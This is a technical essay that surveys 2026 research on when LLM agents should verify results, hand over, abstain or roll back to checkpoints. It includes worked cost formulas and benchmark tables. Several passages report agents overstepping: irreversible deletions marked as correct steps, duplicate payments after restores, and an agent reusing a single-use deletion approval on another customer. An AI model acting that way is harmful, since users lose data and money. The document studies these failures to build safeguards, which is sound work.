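Suppose the revenue total has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a check that costs 1 would catch 80% of wrong totals. If catching an error avoids a loss of 10, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4, which is less than the check costs. If the total determines a payment and the loss is 1,000, the gain is 40. The check breaks even at a loss of 25.

A check has no value if its result can't change what the agent does next. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this for a tool that may have become less reliable unnoticed. Learning the tool's condition has no value if the same amount of checking is best either way.

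Most checks also reject some correct results. If f is the share of correct results that the check rejects and A is the cost of each false alarm, checking pays if

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A.

With f = 10% and A = 20, false alarms add 1.9 to the cost, and the break-even loss rises from 25 to 72.5. Alarms also become less informative as errors become rarer. If 5% of results are wrong, 30% of this check's alarms are about real errors, but that share falls to 7% if only 1% of results are wrong.

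*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, finds that, for this reason, LLM checkers are worth using only in a narrow range of cases, when wrong citations are common or a person reviews the alarms. LLM checkers also cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools, which run locally for a fraction of a cent per citation.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) considers the same trade-off in reverse for verifiers that review a finished run. It calculates how much a wrongly approved run must cost for a verifier that prevents some of these errors to be worth its own cost.

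### Repeat the call, look elsewhere, ask or stop

An agent that doubts a result can repeat the call, try an independent source, ask the user or stop. The table compares these options for a result with a 5% chance of being wrong. The costs and the shares of errors caught are made up, and we ignore false alarms. The last four columns give the expected gain over simply continuing, each for a different loss from an uncaught error.

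| Option | Errors caught (%) | Cost | Loss of 50 | Loss of 500 | Loss of 2,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 20 | 1 | −0.5 | 4 | 19 | 99 |
| Independent source | 80 | 5 | −3 | 15 | 75 | 395 |
| Ask the user | 95 | 10 | −7.6 | 13.8 | 85 | 465 |
| Stop | 100 | 20 | −17.5 | 5 | 80 | 480 |

With these numbers, the agent should continue when the loss is 50, use an independent source at 500, ask the user at 2,000 and stop at 10,000. Repeating the call takes little effort, but it wouldn't catch a persistent fault such as the truncated read.

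Abstaining is the best choice at the highest stakes because every check misses some errors. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives the same pattern for an agent that is about to act on something in its memory. If checking takes little enough effort, the agent should act at low stakes, check at medium stakes and abstain at high stakes. Checking remains better than abstaining at any stakes, however high, only if the checker never makes mistakes.

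If an agent can only continue or stop, it should stop when the risk of error exceeds a threshold. For example, an agent that loses 20 by stopping and 1,000 by acting on a wrong result should stop when the chance of error exceeds 2%. Lin and colleagues trace this rule to Chow's 1970 work. They also explain that the rule no longer works when the agent can ask someone for help, because the helper's accuracy then matters too.

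Suppose an agent loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.1 points for asking an expert. On one question, the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong and the expert 25%. The agent should answer by itself, because its expected loss is 0.30 points if it does and 0.35 if it asks. On another question, the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong and the expert 2%. Here the agent should ask, even though it is less uncertain, because asking reduces its expected loss from 0.20 points to 0.12.

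Asking the user a question takes their time and patience, and that burden is hard to measure. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had agents estimate how much an answer would improve their decision and ask only if the gain exceeded the burden on the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and up to 1.36 utility points better when the burden of asking was high.

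Agents may need explicit probabilities to make this trade-off. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives them to the model in the prompt. In one of its tasks, the agent can guess which bag holds a prize or look inside a bag first, but each look shrinks the prize. Suppose there are two bags, exactly one holds the prize, and the first has a 60% chance. Guessing the first bag wins 60% of the prize's value on average. One look reveals which bag holds the prize, so looking first is better if the prize keeps more than 60% of its value.

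### Equal risk, different actions

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that an agent's risk of failure is the wrong quantity for deciding when to step in. What matters is the intervention advantage, the expected gain from intervening now over letting the agent continue. For an intervention i and a run with history h, it is

A_i(h) = E[U | do i, h] − E[U | continue, h],

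where U is the value of the outcome after costs.

Two runs with the same risk of failure can require different actions. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose both runs have a 60% chance of failing, success is worth 100 points, and having a stronger model take over subtracts 10 points. After the agent opens the wrong file, a takeover raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, so its advantage is 90 − 40 − 10 = 40 points. After the agent sends the email, the message can't be taken back, so a takeover raises the chance of success only to 45%, and its advantage is 45 − 40 − 10 = −5 points. A takeover before the email was sent could still have corrected the address.

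Ordinary logs show only what followed the action the agent took. Zhang and colleagues replayed runs of two small agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ALFWorld to find out what would have followed other actions. They stopped each replay at a chosen point and tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an idealised expert, and quitting, which was worth zero. A controller's regret is the average value it loses by not choosing the best of these three actions.

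A controller had a regret of 0.513 when it used a predicted risk of failure, and 0.094 when it used the same type of model, trained on the same inputs, to predict the value of a handover. When the predicted risk was above 0.7, the best action was to hand over in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%. Recalibrating a risk score can't separate the handover cases from the quitting cases, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Recalibrating the agents' confidence scores cut their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged.

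The researchers then ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 in place of the idealised expert. The risk-based controller handed over 48% of runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all runs succeeded. But a failure lowered the score as much as a success raised it, and the better controller scored only 0.03 higher than it would have by quitting every task immediately. So it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from giving up at the right time.

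The advantage of training on intervention outcomes also depends on having a useful intervention. On school mathematics and HotpotQA, the only intervention was to have the same model verify its work and answer again. The training reduced regret by only 0.029 on school mathematics and 0.019 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA reduction could be due to chance.

Some interventions ruin runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. Let F be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

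F × r − (1 − F) × d,

which is positive only if F > d/(r + d).

In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, 89% of runs failed without intervention. Intervening rescued about 12% of those runs but made about 56% of the otherwise successful ones fail, so it helps overall only when the failure rate is above 0.56/0.68 = 82%. The pilot's failure rate was above that threshold, and on all 202 tasks the best version of the intervention raised success slightly, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

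On HotpotQA, where agents succeed more often, no version did better than leaving the agent alone. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% when interrupted just as often but at random steps. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, so better predictions would not have solved the problem. Nearly all of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps.

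### What happens after the first mistake

Stepping in at the right moment requires a checker that can tell where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs on software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, and had people identify the first mistake in each. A step counted as a mistake if it met three conditions:

1. The agent committed to a decision, as opposed to just reading something.
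2. The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
3. It took the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the mistake was.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, they never acknowledged the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. Without an error message, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

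The labels also show that errors cluster. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. These rates give the 11-to-14-fold ratios mentioned earlier, which don't prove that one error causes the next.

Recovery depended far more on the kind of task than on whether the agent noticed its mistake. In software engineering, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether they had noticed or not. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because tests show a software agent when something is wrong and whether a fix has worked. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways too, and the researchers describe these comparisons as directional.

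Checkers that look for failed commands will mostly find consequences of earlier mistakes. LLM judges classified 45% of 6,967 mistakes as faulty actions, but only 24% of first mistakes. They classified 35% of all mistakes, and 46% of first mistakes, as faults in reasoning and planning.

About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that the annotators had labelled correct, so the end of the run showed no sign of trouble. The figure is high partly because some failed runs had no single mistake that annotators could point to, and such runs end on a correct step by definition. They made up about 43% of failed runs across the whole collection, and a checker that looks for the first mistake can't help with them.

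The step labels also miss some harmful actions. In a separate audit, an LLM judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as overwriting files or deleting databases, and three quarters were irreversible. The annotators had labelled 54% of these steps as correct. An agent can delete somebody's data while still making progress towards a solution, so a checker trained on such labels may learn to accept harmful steps.

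### Can models find the first mistake?

Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark from 1,423 of these runs, with 44,341 labelled steps in total. Six models read each run from start to finish and named the step with the first mistake. The table covers only runs that contained a mistake.

| Judge | Software, exact step (%) | Software, within 3 steps (%) | Computer use, exact step (%) | Computer use, within 3 steps (%) | Science, exact step (%) |
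|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 39.5 |

The best judge found the exact step of the mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Scores were higher on science, but those runs were much shorter, and only 38 of them contained a mistake. Annotators of the science runs also had suggestions from models, which may have brought their labels closer to model outputs. Newer models may do better, but these judges had access to the end of each run, which a checker working during the run would not.

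Rahman and colleagues conclude that telling whether a run contains a mistake is much easier than finding the mistake. Their evidence is the judges' F1 scores, which reached 88% on computer use and 70% on software. But three quarters of the computer-use runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%. On software, flagging every run would score 68%, more than five of the six judges scored.

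The judges also made opposite kinds of error. The published scores imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the software runs that contained a mistake, but also about 55% of those that didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and 17%, respectively. With the costs from the start of this section and mistakes in 5% of runs, GPT-5.5 would break even at a loss of about 280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 270, compared with 72.5 for the hypothetical check.

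*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on 1,000 shorter runs totalling 8,509 steps. The tasks covered factual questions, general research, function calls and customer service. Human annotators labelled each step as correct, neutral or wrong. Steps that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated.

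The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, and in 65.8% of runs it correctly identified the first mistake or recognised that there was none. The 65.8% includes runs without a mistake, which a judge would get right by approving every step, so we can't compare it with the 26.8% from TRAVERSE.

Both judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail labelled too many steps as correct. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing useful. It often becomes clear only later in the run whether such a step was wasted effort.

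### Choosing among finished runs

Small models seem able to learn to find mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs. Scout first learned to imitate written analyses of each step, then wrote its own and received a reward for matching the human labels.

Most steps are correct, so the reward has to discourage the verifier from approving everything. For runs with a mistake, Scout's reward multiplies the share of correct steps approved by the share of wrong steps caught. A verifier that approves everything therefore scores zero on this part, whereas averaging the two shares would have given it 0.5. A verifier that approves 90% of correct steps and catches half of the wrong ones scores 0.45. A smaller part of the reward depends on correctly judging whether the run contains a mistake.

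Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger judges, including on science runs, which were not in its training data. They also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Success with one attempt (%) | Success when Scout chooses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8 | 90.2 |
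| SWE-bench Verified | about 3 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| BixBench | 16 | 50.1 | 53.2 |

The largest gain is on terminal tasks, which also supplied most of Scout's training runs. The terminal benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain is seven or eight tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, success was 84.3%. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3 Flash reached 77.4% as the verifier, three tasks in 500 behind Scout. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best single agent in that comparison, solved 76.8% with one attempt, 1.2 points below Scout.

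None of this shows that Scout can stop an error during a run, because a verifier that chooses among finished runs can use how each one ended and never interrupts an agent. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could flag the first mistake as it happens, but they didn't test this. Vasudev and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their critic was accurate but did harm once it could intervene. In their HotpotQA tests, perfect predictions of failure would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11.

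Step labels can also help a judge choose among several attempts. Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight attempts at each question from GAIA. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode picked a correct answer 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each run had succeeded, and 64.2% when its step labels decided among the runs it had judged successful. The scores are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would make the gain about four questions. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 77.4%. The weakest judge scored 43.4% with the same method, less than the 49.1% from taking the most common answer.

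Choosing among runs also requires the agent to do the whole task several times, which rules it out for tasks that send real messages or payments.

### Tests, judges and self-review

The main kinds of checker differ in what they compare a result with, and so in what they miss.

| Checker | What it relies on | What it tends to miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code test | A rule, a known answer or a recalculation | Anything that no rule covers, such as missing input rows |
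| Model judge | What a general model knows and can infer from the run | The exact step, with many false alarms or many missed errors |
| Trained step verifier | Labelled mistakes from earlier runs | Kinds of harm that the labels don't count as mistakes |
| Self-review | A second look by the model that did the work | Mistakes that the model would make again |

If a code test exists, it is usually the best place to start, because it takes few resources to run and isn't affected by the model's misconceptions. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a company's agent that has ordinary spreadsheet software recalculate its results. This gave most of the benefit of a more elaborate verification system for much less engineering work. However, such tests can fail to detect missing data, as the Monitor's recalculations showed, because the figures in half a file can still add up.

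A model can review its own answers without a test, but without outside feedback this can make them worse, because each round spoils some right answers as well as correcting some wrong ones. If a round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, a model that was right 50% of the time improves to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, but one that was right 80% of the time falls to 78%. If the rates stay the same, further rounds bring both models towards 75%, for the same reason that the share of clean runs levelled off in the repair model.

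*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that the models it tested failed to recognise many of their correct answers and kept revising them, so over several rounds they broke more answers than they fixed.

One reason may be that models treat their own work differently from outside input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a test by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared as outside input. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The paper therefore proposes that the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own. That might remove the blind spot, though the paper's experiments don't measure this directly.

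Using a different model is another way to get an independent view. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites evidence that models favour their own output, and compares this kind of review to the old software engineering practice of having separate teams write the same program so that their errors differ. A fair test gives the original model as many review calls as the second one, since some of the gain may come from the extra calls. A second model won't help if both read the same truncated file.

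*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-review improved on ordinary prompting for tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning and word games. The gains were most consistent on tasks where an answer is easy to verify. For example, a model asked for a sentence of exactly twelve words can count them to check the length, but not to check whether the sentence is true.

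Agents that can run commands can test their work instead of just rereading it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten such agents on a version of Terminal-Bench. The agents tried to verify 99.5% of their complete solutions, and when a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. However, many wrong solutions still passed the agents' checks. When the agents found a real error, they repaired it only 49% of the time, ranging from 24% to 76% across models.

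A lower repair rate makes a check less valuable. If a check catches 80% of errors but the agent repairs only half of those and ignores the rest, the check prevents the loss from only 40% of errors. The break-even loss in the first example would then double from 25 to 50. An agent can avoid this by stopping or asking for help when it finds an error it can't repair.

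## What can checkpoints and rollback repair?

An agent that finds an error can try to fix it and carry on, but copies of the error may remain in its context, notes and files. With rollback, the system instead restores the agent and its environment to a checkpoint, which is a copy of their state saved earlier in the run, and the agent continues from there.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

Suppose the agent with the truncated revenue file has written the false total into a notes file and started a small web server that displays it. It then sees a directory listing that gives the file's size as twice what it read. A rollback would go like this:

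1. The system has been saving checkpoints all along, including one just before the agent read the file.
2. The agent detects the problem from the directory listing.
3. The agent, or a separate controller, chooses the latest checkpoint from before the mistake.
4. The system restores everything in that checkpoint and removes whatever came later.
5. The agent continues with a note about what went wrong, such as "the first read returned half the file, so count the lines first".

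A perfect restore also removes the agent's knowledge of the error, so without the note the agent would probably make the same call again.

| Part of the state | What stays wrong if the rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Context | The false total and the reasoning built on it |
| Memory outside the context | A stored "fact" that the agent can retrieve again later |
| Files and databases | The notes file with the false total |
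| Running processes | The server, which still displays the old figure |

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files at every call to the model. After a rollback, the system uses a log to rebuild the run up to the checkpoint without running any commands again. It doesn't save running processes, so the server in the example could still be running after the rollback. Lower-level tools such as CRIU can save processes, but they don't determine which point an agent should return to.

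### How often to check

A checkpoint is useful only if something detects the error, and checking takes work. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error, and a check is always right but takes as much work as two steps. The system saves a checkpoint if the check finds no error; otherwise, the agent goes back to the last checkpoint and redoes the steps since then. We ignore the work of saving and restoring.

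With a single check after 100 steps, each attempt takes 102 steps and passes with probability 0.99^100 = 0.366. The agent needs 1/0.366 = 2.73 attempts on average, or 279 steps. With a check every 10 steps, each attempt at a block takes 12 steps and passes with probability 0.904, so the ten blocks take 10 × 12/0.904 = 133 steps on average.

| Steps between checks | Average cost of 100 steps of work |
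|---|---|
| 1 | 303 |
| 5 | 147 |
| 10 | 133 |
| 20 | 134 |
| 50 | 172 |
| 100 | 279 |

Checking after every step costs even more than checking once at the end.

To find the best interval, let e be the chance of error per step, c the cost of a check and n the number of steps between checks. Each step of useful work then costs

(n + c) / (n(1 − e)^n)

steps on average. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

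n(n + c) = −c / ln(1 − e) ≈ c/e.

With our numbers, n is 13.1, and the agent takes about 131 steps to complete 100 steps of work. When c is small compared with n, the rule simplifies to n ≈ √(c/e), or 14.1 here. An agent that makes four times as many errors should check about twice as often. A rough estimate of the error rate is good enough, since the total number of steps is nearly the same for any interval from 10 to 20 steps.

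Engineers have long faced a similar choice with computers that crash. Young's formula from 1974 sets the time between checkpoints at √(2Cμ), where C is the time it takes to save one and μ is the average time between failures. With C = 2 and μ = 100 steps, this gives 20 steps. This interval is longer than ours by a factor of √2 because a crash is noticed immediately and wastes, on average, only half the interval. A silent error is noticed only at the next check, so the agent has to redo the whole block. For an interval of n steps, the waste per step is roughly C/n + n/(2μ) for crashes and c/n + en for silent errors, and each sum is smallest when its two terms are equal.

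*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that Young's formula still holds when errors are detected after a delay. In that model, the delay doesn't depend on the interval between checkpoints, so it adds the same loss to every error. The result doesn't apply to an agent whose errors are detected only when somebody checks, because a longer interval then also means a longer delay.

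Since saving usually takes much less work than checking, a system can save at every step and check less often. If the checker could identify the exact step of the first mistake, the agent could keep the sound steps before it. In our example, with a check every 20 steps, this would reduce the average work only slightly, from 131 to about 122 steps. If the checker picked a step after the first mistake, rolling back to that point would leave the error in place. The judges on TRAVERSE usually missed the exact step in software runs, so it is usually safer to go back further than seems necessary.

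### What the calculation assumes

Real checks miss some errors. Suppose the check approves 30% of the blocks that contain an error. A block then passes with probability 0.904 + 0.096 × 0.3 = 0.933, and a block that has passed is clean with probability 0.904/0.933 = 0.969. With checks every 10 steps, the whole run ends clean with probability 0.969^10 = 0.73. If the check approves 70% of bad blocks, that probability falls to 0.49, not much better than the 0.37 without checks.

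The run also looks more efficient as the check misses more errors, because the agent redoes fewer blocks. It takes 129 steps on average when the check misses 30% of errors and 124 when it misses 70%. False alarms make the run longer. It takes 147 steps instead of 133 when a check that catches every error also rejects 10% of the sound blocks.

These probabilities assume that each check can only catch errors from its own block. In practice, a later check might catch an old error, but by then every checkpoint since the error contains it, and going back to the latest one would restore it. The system therefore has to keep older checkpoints. If the error is older than all of them, the agent has to start again, and if the error was in the request or the original files, restarting won't remove it.

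The most important assumption is that each step has the same 1% chance of error on every retry, whatever happened last time. A file reader that returns the same half of the file every time violates this. Suppose half the failing blocks would fail on every attempt. Then 39% of runs would contain at least one such block, and with a perfect check those runs would never finish. With a check that misses 30% of errors, the agent would accept the bad block, with its error, after about three attempts on average.

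Such errors seem common, since Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

### When the agent decides to go back

AgentRewind lets the agent decide whether to roll back and gives it two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. The other returns to a chosen checkpoint and carries back a note from the agent, which might say which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try instead.

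Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order whenever the agent submits its work. The agent learns only the first requirement it hasn't met. A run fails when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement, and there is no other limit.

Many of the tasks involve actions that ordinary tools can't undo. In one, the agent has to remove leaked credentials from a code repository's history and also recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. If it cleans the history first, it can no longer recover that work.

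The researchers compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. "Continue" carries on from the current state after a rejected submission. "Restart" resets the files and the context and begins again with notes on earlier failures. "Safety review" works like Continue, except that a second model blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, averaged over three runs.

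| Strategy | GPT-5.4 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Restart | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Safety review | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

AgentRewind did best with both models, but restarting with notes gave more than half of AgentRewind's gain over Continue. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference in success between AgentRewind and Restart was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

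One task shows what a restart can lose. The agent had to repair a software library and then make a catalogue of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. With Continue, the agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files. It couldn't recreate them exactly and met 9 of the 10 requirements. With Restart, it got the files back each time but also lost the finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program, and met all 10 requirements.

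The gain over Continue was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, a difference of about four of the 89 tasks. Restarting lowered success to 70.8%.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed under Continue and made two copies of each final state. The agent completed the task in 8% of the copies where it could only carry on and 30% of those where it could also go back. This is good evidence that going back helps, because both copies started from the same failure, although most runs still failed even when the agent could go back.

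An incomplete rollback can be worse than no rollback. When the system restored the context but not the files, the agent worked with files that no longer matched its context, and GPT-5.4's success on MettleBench fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for Continue. Restoring everything without adding the note gave 51.2%, also below Continue. The model ran at temperature zero, which makes it choose the most likely text each time, so an agent with the same context would tend to make the same choice again. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, slightly above Continue.

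The agent decides when to go back, but MettleBench's checking program detects failures and gives the agent a reliable verdict after every submission. Zhuang and colleagues list this reliance on outside validation as a limitation. Few real tasks come with such a checker, and the agent would probably do worse with a model judge that misses errors.

AgentRewind saves checkpoints from the start of the run, so there is always one from before the agent's own first mistake. But in runs with more than 80 checkpoints, the list may leave out the one the agent needs.

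### When a reviewer decides

A reviewer can step in when the agent hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system called RIR (Rollback-Induced Reflection) on this idea in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the run on its own schedule. After each inspection it rates the urgency from 0 to 1, and the next inspection comes 8 − 4 × urgency steps later, which is 4 steps at the highest urgency and 8 at the lowest.

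If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system narrows down which part of the run caused the failure. Within that part, it chooses the latest checkpoint from which the same failure wouldn't recur. It then writes notes for the next attempt on how the environment works, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. The notes should leave out claims about the current state, which may be false after the rollback. For example, they can include "Cabinet 1 contained a candle when the agent opened it" but not "the agent is holding the soap".

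Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and general research questions (GAIA). In each test, the reviewer used the same model as the agent. The table compares RIR's average success rate with those of three of the five baselines. ReAct has no recovery method. After a failed attempt, Reflexion starts again with notes on what went wrong. GA-Rollback inspects the run at intervals and goes back when it finds an unreliable step.

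| Model | *ReAct* (%) | Reflexion (%) | GA-Rollback (%) | RIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 58.1 | 47.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 76.5 |

RIR beat the best baseline by 3 to 7 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3, every other recovery method did worse than no recovery, and GA-Rollback lost 15 points. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task with this model, while RIR did so less than once.

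Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy that can choose any checkpoint is at least as good as the best policy with a limited choice. They point out that this doesn't guarantee a real system will choose well.

To separate the effects of rollback and notes, they tested each alone on 271 ScienceWorld tasks.

| Model | Neither (%) | Notes only (%) | Rollback only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
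| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 79.7 |

The combination did best with all three models. But with this many tasks, a success rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. That also makes it hard to say what should trigger a review. With DeepSeek-V3, success was 73.4% when only the agent could trigger one and 74.5% when only a fixed schedule did. Using the agent and the fixed schedule together gave 69.0%, while using the agent and an adaptive schedule gave 76.8%. There is no obvious reason why the agent and the fixed schedule should do worse together than either alone, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

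Two failed runs show why a retry often isn't independent of earlier attempts. Yu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and gave the agent more steps than usual, so the runs don't show how common such failures are.

In the first, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it began by picking up a hand towel. It could hold only one object, so every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed these failures to the sink and the other objects. Six of the nine rollbacks returned to the same checkpoint, where the agent was already holding the towel. One rollback went back to the start, but by then the notes listed the cloth as something the agent couldn't use, and the agent picked up the towel again.

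In the second run, the agent had to make red paper from a recipe that called for mixing paper and red paint. It had trouble picking up the paper and concluded that it was using the wrong name for it. Over 14 rollbacks and 150 steps, it tried 39 times to look at or pick up the paper under slightly different names and never tried to mix anything.

A note can therefore preserve an error after a rollback has removed every other trace of it. One remedy would be to record what the tools returned separately from the agent's explanation. "The agent tried to take the cloth while holding a towel, and nothing happened" is a safer note than "the cloth can't be picked up". RIR's instructions already call for the conditions of each failure, but the notes in the first run still left them out.

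### Effects that a rollback can't undo

Rollback restores only what the system controls. RIR restores the household and science tasks by resetting the simulation and repeating the earlier actions. This is harmless in a simulation, but in a real system it would send every earlier message again. AgentRewind uses its log to avoid repeating actions, but it can't undo the effects of the steps it discards. If one of those steps was a payment, the money is still gone and the restored context has no record of it.

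In the earlier example with a perfect check every 10 steps, the agent redoes about one block per run on average. If every block includes a payment, the agent makes about one duplicate payment per run. If it instead redoes all 100 steps until a final check passes, it makes about 17 duplicate payments.

Ordinary software usually protects against repeated requests by attaching an identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. If a bank receives the same key twice, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again. This works because ordinary software reuses the key when it repeats a request. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request anew after a restore, so the key may not match.

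*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring a checkpoint could cost a user 500 dollars. An agent transfers 500 dollars to Bob under a reference number it has just generated. Bob's receipt service then sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The system restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment.

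The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without one did. Ten duplicates in 10 runs is still compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The test also used only one model and a setup designed to expose the problem, so it shows that duplicates happen easily but not how often they happen in practice.

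They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with tool side effects for all of them, including duplicate emails and charges. None guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The survey draws on bug reports, forum posts and documentation, and some of the reports concern ordinary retries or agents working in parallel. It is therefore evidence that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

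A rollback can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In a second test, the agent went back to a point where it still held a single-use approval for deleting one customer's data, and tried to use it for another customer. Both attempts worked when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but none worked when the service kept a list of used approvals.

### Keys, effect logs and compensating actions

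The key should stay the same across restores, so the model must not be free to invent a new one. One fix is to have ordinary code create the key from the payment's purpose, such as "March commission".

A stable key isn't enough if the agent went back because the amount was wrong. Suppose the agent pays the commission of 3,200 dollars, discovers the truncated file, goes back, and tries to pay the correct 4,875 dollars. If it uses the same key, a bank that checks only the key will treat the request as a repeat and pay nothing more. If it uses a new key, the bank will pay 4,875 dollars on top of the 3,200.

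After a rollback, the agent still needs to know about any payment it has already sent. An effect log records every external effect in storage that rollback doesn't change. The system should write each entry before it sends the request, because a crash right after the payment would otherwise leave no record of it. If a crash leaves an entry without a result, the agent has to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

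ACRFence is a proposed log of this kind. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the recorded ones and applies three rules:

- If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one and differs only in details such as the time or reference number, the agent gets the recorded response and the system sends nothing.
- If it differs in something important, such as the recipient, the system blocks it and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch.
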